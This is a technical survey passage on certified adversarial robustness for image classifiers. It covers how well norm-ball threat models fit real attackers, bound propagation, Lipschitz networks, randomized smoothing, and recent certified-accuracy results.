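If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves this with a classifier that returns the label of the nearest class. An image altered by less than r stays within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label doesn't change.

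They also measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes).

| Data set | Smallest distance | Half of it | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) | 0.031 (8/255) |
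| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) | 0.005 |

The usual radii are all below the limit, although for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet this holds only after removing a few images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, but Yang and colleagues argue that such pairs must be rare because the test sets contain none.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that a robust classifier can exist without anyone being able to train it. Suppose each input encodes the label twice, once as the sign of a number so small that an attacker can reverse it, and once as an arbitrary function of thousands of large binary values. A learner quickly finds the sign and labels clean inputs perfectly. A robust classifier would need the arbitrary function, but the training examples don't determine its value on combinations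 they don't include.

### When the correct label changes inside the ball

Half the distance between classes is only an upper limit on the radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the correct label can change well within this limit. They looked for *invariance-based* adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that the true label changes but the classifier's prediction does not. In an ordinary adversarial example, the prediction changes and the true label stays the same.

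The researchers' automated attack starts with an MNIST digit and looks for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then alters the original towards that image, within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same radius. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

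| ℓ∞ radius | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People relabelled about a quarter of the hand-altered MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3, even though that radius looks safe judging by the distances between classes. This happens because the digits in MNIST are all centred and straightened. The dataset therefore leaves out many images that people would recognize, and the closest image with a different label may be one of them.

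A classifier certified at such a radius must make mistakes, because its prediction stays the same throughout the ball even where the true label changes. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. On the 100 images from the automated attack, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

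The two percentages for radius 0.4 also give a rough upper bound on the network's accuracy under attack. If 87% of digits have a certificate and 88% can be altered within that radius so that people label them differently, at least 75% are in both groups. An attacker can make the network wrong on all of these, so its accuracy under attack, judged by the labels people give the altered images, is at most 25%. This assumes that the 50 hand-altered digits are typical. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but Mangal and colleagues' theorem, which turns certified accuracy into a lower bound on accuracy under attack, doesn't apply here because it assumes that true labels stay constant within the radius.

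Undefended networks did better on these images than adversarially trained ones. Among the automatically generated examples at radius 0.4 that people relabelled, an undefended network agreed with the new label 51% of the time, compared with 16% for a network adversarially trained at radius 0.3. Training with rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

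The effect is more visible on MNIST than on other data sets because MNIST is easy enough for networks to be robust at large radii. But Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, just below the limit of 27/255 derived from the distances between classes. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and shower curtains are an ImageNet class. The usual radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is well below these values.

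The danger of certifying too large an ℓ2 radius depends on how much of the image determines the label. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, far beyond the radii that Cohen and colleagues certified. But in an image given to a traffic-light classifier, a distant lamp might fill only four pixels. Turning it from pure red to pure green changes two values in each pixel by 1, for an ℓ2 distance of √8 ≈ 2.83. A certificate with radius 3.0 around the original image would guarantee that the classifier still outputs "red" for the green light.

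Step 4 should include people who try to change the label, because random noise of the same size rarely changes it. If they fail on all of 300 randomly chosen images, the share of images whose label they could change is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. More skilful editors might still succeed.

### Do real attackers stay inside a ball?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that norm balls describe few real attackers. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

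| What the attacker may submit | Example | Does a small norm ball contain the attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| A given image with undetectable changes | They found no convincing case | Only some of them |
| A given image with any changes that preserve its content | Pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a screen | No |
| Any input that looks genuine | Disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards | No |
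| Any input with the required content | Spam image drawn from scratch | No |
| Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone | No |

Even a change that people barely notice, such as shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, can produce a large ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance. If a 224-by-224 photograph has a sharp black-and-white edge from top to bottom, this shift changes 672 values by 1, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 26 and an ℓ∞ distance of 1.

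Attackers also have easier options. Researchers often motivate norm balls with subtly altered stop signs, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a vandal can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. To test a norm-ball defence against a less constrained attacker, they took an MNIST network that nobody had yet broken at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. Its accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker could change any background pixels but not the digit. Drawing random lines across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts.

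Their other objection concerns ordinary errors. An attacker who may submit many images can keep submitting them until the classifier gets one wrong, and many defences make such errors more common. Whether such a defence lowers the overall error rate depends on how often attackers appear. Of the two classifiers compared earlier, A has a clean error of 5% and an adversarial risk of 20%, and B has 7% and 12%. If a share p of inputs comes from a norm-ball attacker, their error rates are 5% + 15p and 7% + 5p, in percentage points, so B has the lower error rate only when p exceeds 20%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of real networks, in which the robust one has the lower error rate only if at least 7.1% of inputs are attacks.

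Mangal and colleagues say critics usually call the norm ball too weak a threat model because real attackers don't respect the limit, and too strong because it lets the attacker set every pixel, which requires complete control of the input. They reply that norm-ball robustness is a minimum requirement for using a classifier where security matters, and that nobody can specify semantic similarity formally enough for certification.

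The minimum-requirement argument works if the attacker can produce every change in the ball and none of them alters the true label. Anyone who can submit an edited image file meets the first condition. If such an attacker can fool the classifier with tiny changes, it will be no safer when larger ones are also allowed. Ian Goodfellow, who wrote the 2018 paper with Gilmer but disagreed with part of it, adds that errors matter more for security when attackers can find and repeat them easily, and a single gradient step finds such an error for most undefended networks.

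The argument fails for an attacker who puts stickers on a stop sign, because they can't set individual pixels. A classifier might be vulnerable to norm-ball attacks and still withstand every attack available to them. Meeting a minimum requirement also doesn't show that a classifier is secure, as the background attack on MNIST demonstrates.

The claim about semantic similarity has some mathematical support. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. With an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, you could classify every image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task itself.

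A useful threat model doesn't need an aligned distance. It can leave out many harmless changes, as long as it includes the changes the attacker can make and excludes any that alter the label. Mangal and colleagues themselves note that researchers can certify rotations by bounding the angle. The difficulty of defining similarity is a good reason to prefer sets with an explicit formula, but a norm ball is only one such set.

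### What carries over to other attacks

Norm-ball robustness would be more valuable if it extended to attacks outside the ball. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports the accuracy of networks trained against one kind of attack and tested on twelve. The StAdv attack bends the image slightly.

| Attack used in training | No attack | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Recolouring | All twelve |
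|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 90.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% | 5.3% | 33.9% | 0.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 84.5% | 81.7% | 58.4% | 43.5% | 67.8% | 13.2% |
| StAdv | 83.3% | 77.6% | 1.5% | 69.8% | 13.4% | 1.0% |

The last column gives the share of images that a network labels correctly under all twelve attacks. Training against ℓ∞ carried over best, even to attacks that don't resemble a norm ball, which supports Mangal and colleagues. Yet the ℓ∞ network failed on 87% of images when the attacker could choose any of the twelve. The ℓ2 network had almost no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, so the choice between two norms can matter as much as the choice between a norm and another kind of threat model.

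These figures come from attacks, so true robustness may be lower. If the ℓ∞ network had a certificate at 8/255, converting it to ℓ2 would prove robustness only up to a radius of 0.031, however well the network did against larger ℓ2 attacks. Cullen and colleagues warn that norm-ball certificates are unlikely to help with rotations and shifts.

### Distances closer to human judgement

One alternative is to measure similarity with a neural network. DreamSim, for example, compares the features a network computes for two images, and was trained on people's judgements of which images look alike. The attacker may then submit any image within a chosen DreamSim distance of the original.

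Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker can fool the classifier and the similarity network together, which they say makes any such certificate unsound. Strictly, a proof covering every image within a fixed DreamSim distance would still be valid, but that set might include images that people find very different from the original and leave out others that they can't tell from it. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) say in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that all neural similarity measures are open to such attacks.

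Training against norm-bounded attacks may improve these measures. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) further trained CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which had learned from unlabelled pictures, against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255. Distances between their features then agreed better with human judgements of similarity. This link doesn't seem to hold generally, since *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between robustness and various measures of similarity to human vision, although a few of those measures predicted robustness well.

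Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied all the images a network classifies as cats, including images far from any photograph. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was more than 90% confident in a class, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real pictures of one class. Part of the difference must come from the method, because the initial noise already varies in every direction. But the result shows that almost any noise image is close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

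Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 accepted a narrower range of images. Even the most robust still confidently labelled vast numbers of images that people would not. Certificates around real photographs don't rule out such images, which matters if attackers can submit any input.

Muthukumar and colleagues keep an explicit formula but adapt it to each image. In one of their examples, Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change in colour saturation each alter a picture of a rose hip by 240/255 in ℓ∞ and leave it recognizable. Another change of the same size turns it into something else, so no ℓ∞ ball around the picture can include the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

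Their measure, *projected displacement*, depends on how far a change moves the image towards a different class. Call a direction unsafe if going far enough along it changes the true label. For an unsafe direction u of length 1, let g(u) be the distance at which the label changes. The threat of a change δ is

the largest value of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0)/g(u) over all unsafe directions u,

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the image along u. Suppose an image has two values, the only unsafe direction is (1, 0), and the label changes at distance 2. The change (1, 0) then has a threat of 0.5, while (0, 5) and (−3, 0) have none. In practice nobody knows the true boundary, so the method takes its unsafe directions from the image to training images with other labels.

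The changes whose threat is at most a given limit form a convex set, so existing attacks are easy to adapt to search it. Muthukumar and colleagues attacked several robust networks this way but did not certify them. They also found that their threat measure was about as good as DreamSim at telling harmless changes from harmful ones.

The set also depends heavily on the training images. With 5,000 photographs of 150,528 values each, at least 145,528 independent directions are at right angles to every unsafe direction the method can find. Changes along these directions have a threat of zero at any size within the pixel range. If one of them alters the true label, a certificate for the whole set would again guarantee a mistake.

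## Which norm balls can be certified, and at what cost

A norm ball that fits the attacker is of little use if nobody can certify the network against it. Most certification uses one of three families of methods, which suit different norms. Bound propagation computes a range for every value inside the network and works best for ℓ∞. Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change, which suits ℓ2. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, which suits ℓ2 and ℓ1.

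### Pushing intervals through a small network

Many networks use the *ReLU* function between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden values,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The classifier's score is 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and the label is A if the score is positive. At the input (0, 0) the score is 2.5. Suppose the attacker can perturb the input within an ℓ∞ radius of 1.

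*Interval bound propagation* works out a range for each value from the ranges before it:

1. x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1.
2. x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2.
3. h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2.
4. The score lies between 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and 2.5.

The lower bound is negative, so this method gives no certificate, even though the score never falls below 0.5. The bound is loose because h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1, and h₂ only when x₂ = −1. Using separate intervals loses the information that both hidden values depend on the same x₂.

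*Linear relaxation* keeps that dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1, the line that joins its two end points. Therefore

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x₂ cancels and the lower bound on the score rises to −0.5. That still isn't enough, because the line lies well above the ReLU near its kink at zero.

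*Branch-and-bound* removes this error by splitting the problem at the kinks:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ ≤ 2, so the score is at least 0.5.
- If both are at least 0, then h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so the score is at least 0.5.

These cases cover the whole ball, which proves that the label can't change. Repeating the calculation for a general radius shows how much each method loses:

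| Method | Lower bound on the score at radius r | Largest certified ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.5 − 4r | 0.63 |
| Linear relaxation | 2.5 − 3r | 0.83 |
| Branch-and-bound | 2.5 − 2r | 1.25 |

In a deeper network, each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before it, so the errors compound. Intervals suit ℓ∞ because an ℓ∞ ball is already a box. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius r has corners at distance r√d from the center, while the attacker can move at most r. Linear bounds adapt better to other norms, since the minimum of a linear function over any norm ball follows from the dual norm, as it did for the linear classifier.

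*Semidefinite* relaxations also constrain products of hidden values. They usually give tighter bounds than linear relaxations but take much longer to compute. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, ran a linear verifier first and a semidefinite one only on the images it failed to certify. On an MNIST network with ℓ∞ perturbations, the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22% of images in 156 minutes, while the combination certified 36% in 72 minutes. Combining verifiers is safe because each image needs only one valid proof. Attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robust, so the share that is actually robust lies between 36% and 48%.

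The linear verifier certified 14% of images by itself, the semidefinite verifier certified 22%, and together they certified 36%, so apparently no image was certified by both. This is odd because the semidefinite relaxation is tighter and should in principle certify every image the linear one does. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge.

### Why exact verification is NP-complete

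Each ReLU whose input may have either sign can double the number of cases. Fifty such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases, although good bounds let branch-and-bound skip most of them in practice. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their proof uses a link to the satisfiability of logical formulas, which Brau and colleagues describe.

A small construction shows why the two problems are related. Take a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and m conditions such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. All inputs together then form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every variable is 0.5. The expression

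1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

is 1 if this condition holds and 0 if it fails. To stop the attacker from using values such as 0.5, subtract a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a. This penalty is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1.

The sum of the m conditions, minus all the penalties, reaches m only at a solution of the puzzle. If the network changes its label when this total reaches m, an attack exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A complete verifier that runs in polynomial time could therefore solve every such puzzle in polynomial time, and no known algorithm does that.

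The problem is also in NP, and therefore NP-complete, because a proposed attack pattern can be checked in polynomial time. Once the pattern specifies which ReLUs are positive, the network is linear, and linear programming can determine whether any input in the ball fits the pattern and changes the label.

The theorem concerns the worst-case network, and real networks can be much easier to verify, but verifying them still takes considerable computation. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed branch-and-bound up to 600 seconds per image. If all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images needed that long, one run would take 69 days on a single machine. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) ran complete verification on a cluster with four H100 GPUs per node.

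### Training a network that a verifier can handle

Adversarial training produces networks that withstand strong attacks, but verifiers can certify almost none of this robustness. De Palma compared such networks with networks of the same architecture trained for verification. The attack results come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and the certified figures come from the first 500 test images.

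| Training on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| For verification | 2/255 | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| For verification | 8/255 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

At radius 8/255, the adversarially trained network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 0% and 41.6%. The other network's lower and upper bounds are nearly equal at that radius, so a better verifier would add very little. The tradeoff for this provability is a 23-point drop in ordinary accuracy.

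*Certified training* puts the bounds into the loss. The loss at an attacked input is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, and interval propagation gives an upper bound. One method combines the two by taking a weighted average of their score gaps. Suppose the attack leaves the correct class 3 points ahead, while the interval bound allows it to fall 5 points behind. With a weight of 0.1 on the interval bound, training uses a gap of 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. A weight of 0 gives adversarial training, and a weight of 1 gives pure interval training.

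Training with intervals, the loosest relaxation, tends to produce better networks than training with tighter relaxations, because the loss varies more smoothly. Engineers therefore train with intervals and then verify with branch-and-bound. De Palma adds a penalty that keeps the network's internal features close to those of an adversarially trained one. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, averaged over six runs. At 8/255, certified accuracy barely changed.

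### Lipschitz networks

A function is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if moving its input by a distance t moves its output by at most Lt. Suppose the list of class scores is L-Lipschitz, and let M be the *margin*, the winning score minus the runner-up.

An attack δ changes the scores by some vector v of length at most L‖δ‖₂. To close the margin efficiently, the attacker would lower the winning score by ‖v‖₂/√2 and raise the runner-up by the same amount. The margin then falls by √2‖v‖₂, and no other vector of that length lowers it more. The label is therefore safe as long as

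‖δ‖₂ < M/(√2 L).

With M = 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. Every other class has a lower score than the runner-up, so the same radius applies to all of them.

The hard part is finding a small valid L. A linear layer stretches lengths by at most its largest singular value and ReLU never stretches them, so the product of the layers' largest singular values is a valid L. In the small network above, each of the two layers has a largest singular value of √2, so L = 2. That network has a single score, so the factor √2 drops out of the radius formula and the ℓ2 radius is 2.5/2 = 1.25. In this case the radius is exact, since the change (1.25, 0) brings the score to zero.

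For deep networks, multiplying the layers' stretch factors usually overestimates how much the whole network can stretch a change to the input. Twenty layers that each stretch by 2 give a product of about a million, even if the network never stretches any change that much. A large margin also doesn't guarantee that the decision boundary is far away. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary network classifies with a margin of 10.2, even though the decision boundary is only about 0.07 away. A Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the same image.

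Designers therefore build networks from layers that never stretch, preferably with *orthogonal* weight matrices, which preserve every length. Avoiding stretching isn't enough by itself. If each layer shrank the difference between two classes by 10%, only 3% of it would be left after 32 layers, and the margin would shrink with it. Designers can enforce the constraint at different points:

- In the loss, a penalty on the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes each weight matrix W towards orthogonality without guaranteeing it.
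- In the layer, a formula such as W = exp(θ − θᵀ) gives an orthogonal matrix for any parameters θ. For a 2-by-2 matrix the result is a rotation, and training chooses the angle.
- In the optimizer, each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the last approach. Each step is small, so a few terms of the exponential series are accurate enough. Once per pass through the data, each matrix is replaced with the nearest orthogonal one. Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on convolutions, the layers that ordinarily combine neighbouring pixels. A convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if it shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign. LipNeXt therefore avoids ordinary convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting parts of the features. Its largest network has 2 billion parameters,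 whereas most earlier ones had at most 32 million.

Given a Lipschitz constant L that remains valid under rounding errors, computing the certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network, and the certificate holds with certainty. However, the Lipschitz constraint excludes many architectures. The standard attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

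### How a vote over noise becomes a proof

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the network's internals. It builds a smoothed classifier g from any *base classifier* f. Given an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every value of x. Suppose f returns A on at least a fraction p > 1/2 of these noisy copies, and the attacker then moves the input to x + δ.

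The noisy copies of x + δ follow the same bell-shaped distribution as those of x, but centred at x + δ. All we know about f is that the region it labels A contains at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. So we ask which region containing a share p of those copies would contain the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ.

The *Neyman-Pearson lemma*, a classical result about telling two distributions apart, gives the answer. At a point x + u, the density of the shifted noise divided by the density of the original noise is

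exp[(2⟨δ, u⟩ − ‖δ‖₂²)/(2σ²)].

This ratio depends only on how far u lies in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. A loses the most votes when its region contains the points with the lowest ratios, so the worst-case region is a half-space, made up of every point on the near side of a flat boundary. Swapping any part of this half-space for a part of the other side that is equally probable around x would increase A's share around x + δ.

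The rest is a calculation in one dimension. For the half-space to hold a share p of the noise around x, the cut must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Around x + δ, its share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < r, where

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and a vote share of p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. The radius falls to 0.64 at p = 0.9 and to 0.13 at p = 0.6.

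Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the vote share alone, because f might be that half-space. Actual networks are often somewhat more robust. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found adversarial examples within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of images and within twice the radius for 53%.

Randomized smoothing turns the average-case accuracy of a base classifier f under random noise into a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed classifier g, which takes a majority vote of f's predictions on noisy copies of the input. On a full-size photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × 388 = 194. If f classifies 99% of the noisy copies correctly, g is certified against every change shorter than 1.16. The guarantee doesn't cover f itself, which may still fail on a change of length 0.1, so an engineer who skips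 the vote to save time has no certificate.

Brau and colleagues point out that smoothing is a Lipschitz method. If q(x) is the exact vote share for a label at x, the function Φ⁻¹(q(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for any base classifier. The noise bounds the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal matrices do in a Lipschitz network.

### How many samples a radius needs

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues draw 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to compute a lower confidence bound p on that label's vote share. Each certificate is wrong with probability at most 0.1%, so 10,000 certified images could include up to about ten invalid certificates on average.

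The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n), so no radius can exceed σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

| Samples, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
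| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of samples from 100,000 to a million raises the largest certifiable radius by 14% but takes ten times as much computation. Because of this limit on the radius, several smoothing methods with σ = 0.25 in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) certify between 69% and 97% of MNIST digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0.

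More noise increases the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to classify, so certified accuracy at small radii falls. Someone who knows the required radius in advance can choose the noise level σ to suit it.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting a label without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the vote was too close to decide for 12% of photographs, so the classifier abstained on them. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an image to just inside its certified radius, where the winning label has barely more than half the votes. The classifier may then return no label, even though the winning label hasn't changed. Preventing this takes a stricter certificate that requires a clear majority throughout the ball.

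Because the proof assumes nothing about the base classifier f, f can include a step that removes the noise. Like earlier work, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) puts a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise, in front of BEiT, a large transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures. Smoothing can therefore certify systems built on transformers, which Lipschitz methods so far can't do at useful radii. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that diffusion-based methods still lead on ImageNet, although its own method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

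### The dimension barrier

Changing the shape of the noise changes the norm in which smoothing certifies robustness. Suppose we add uniform noise between −1 and 1 to every input value, so the noisy copies fill a box with sides of length 2. If the attacker moves one value by t, the new box overlaps the old one in a fraction 1 − t/2 of its volume. The winning label's vote share p therefore falls by at most t/2, so the label still wins for any t below 2(p − ½), or 0.98 for p = 0.99. Splitting the same total change among several values leaves at least as much overlap, so 0.98 is an ℓ1 radius regardless of image size.

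*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) shows that noise with cube-shaped level sets, such as uniform noise, is the best choice against ℓ1 attackers for images that barely keep their label under noise. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, it reports certifying 70% of CIFAR-10 images and 55% of ImageNet images with uniform noise, compared with 61% and 48% with the Laplace noise used in earlier work.

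The box fails completely against an ℓ∞ attacker because the overlaps along each coordinate multiply. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 leaves an overlap of about 10⁻²¹. Gaussian noise does better, but an ℓ∞ attacker with radius r can move the image by r√d in ℓ2, so certification requires σΦ⁻¹(p) > r√d. For a radius of 8/255 and p = 0.99, σ must be at least 0.75 for a CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for a photograph with 150,528 values, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

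Yang and colleagues prove that no other noise avoids this problem, even noise whose distribution depends on the image. Smoothing that uses only label statistics can't certify an ℓ∞ radius much above order 1/√d, which is 4.6/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 for the photograph. These values only show the scale, because the theorem doesn't specify a constant factor. For ℓ2 and ℓ1, the limit doesn't shrink as images grow. Gaussian noise achieves the optimal order for every norm.

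The proof assumes that, for any two inputs at distance 1 or more, some base classifier can still tell them apart after the noise is added. In ℓ∞, this includes two photographs that differ only in one pixel, black in one and white in the other. Few image classifiers need to distinguish such a pair, though Yang and colleagues call the assumption very mild. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures tolerate more noise. If a picture becomes four times as wide and high, averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius and √d both quadruple, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The barrier therefore matters most for tasks that depend on fine detail, and enlarging a picture doesn't make the barrier worse.

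Methods that use more than label frequencies are also exempt. Yang and colleagues mention one that computes many additional statistics of the base classifier and is about 100 times slower. They also leave open whether considering more than two classes at once could help.

### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The following results are the highest in their comparisons for the method named. A dash marks a missing figure.

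| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Bound propagation, De Palma | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bound propagation, De Palma | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Bound propagation, De Palma | 43.9% | 32.3% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | ℓ∞, 1/255 | Bound propagation, De Palma | 28.6% | 18.4% | 14.1% |
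| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | – | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 92.7% | – | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 63.6% | – | 55.2% |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 45.5% | – | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 57.0% | – | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz, Hu and colleagues | 41.0% | – | 22.4% |

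Some of these rows are not the best results for their norm and radius. De Palma notes that Lipschitz networks built for ℓ∞ do better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images with smoothing in 2019, while the best Lipschitz network of 2026 certified 22.4%. The Lipschitz certificate, however, holds with certainty and needs only one pass through the network.

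The training data also differ, because Hu and colleagues added images generated by a diffusion model for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without these images, a smaller version of their network had 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255. Their two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, each trained for its own radius, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 belong to different classifiers.

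For ℓ1, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3.0, compared with 27% for Yang and colleagues in 2020. A jump that large needs an independent check, especially of whether the vote shares used to compute the radii are true lower bounds.

Robust accuracy is much higher when it is measured by attacks, without a certificate. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best such result on CIFAR-10, presumably at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. That is about twice the certified accuracy of 35.1%, but only future attacks can show how much of the 74% is actual robustness.

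### Choosing a ball by what is provable

The highest certified accuracies in the table are for very small balls. Within an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change at most 1,296 input values by one 8-bit step each, because √1,296 = 36. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image. Brightening every value by one step would be invisible, but it falls outside the ball, so the 41.2% certified accuracy on ImageNet doesn't cover it.

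Benchmark radii can also be too large. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tests MNIST networks at the common ℓ∞ radii of 0.1 and 0.3. A relabelling experiment by Tramèr and colleagues showed that high certified accuracy at 0.3 comes partly from counting wrong answers as correct.

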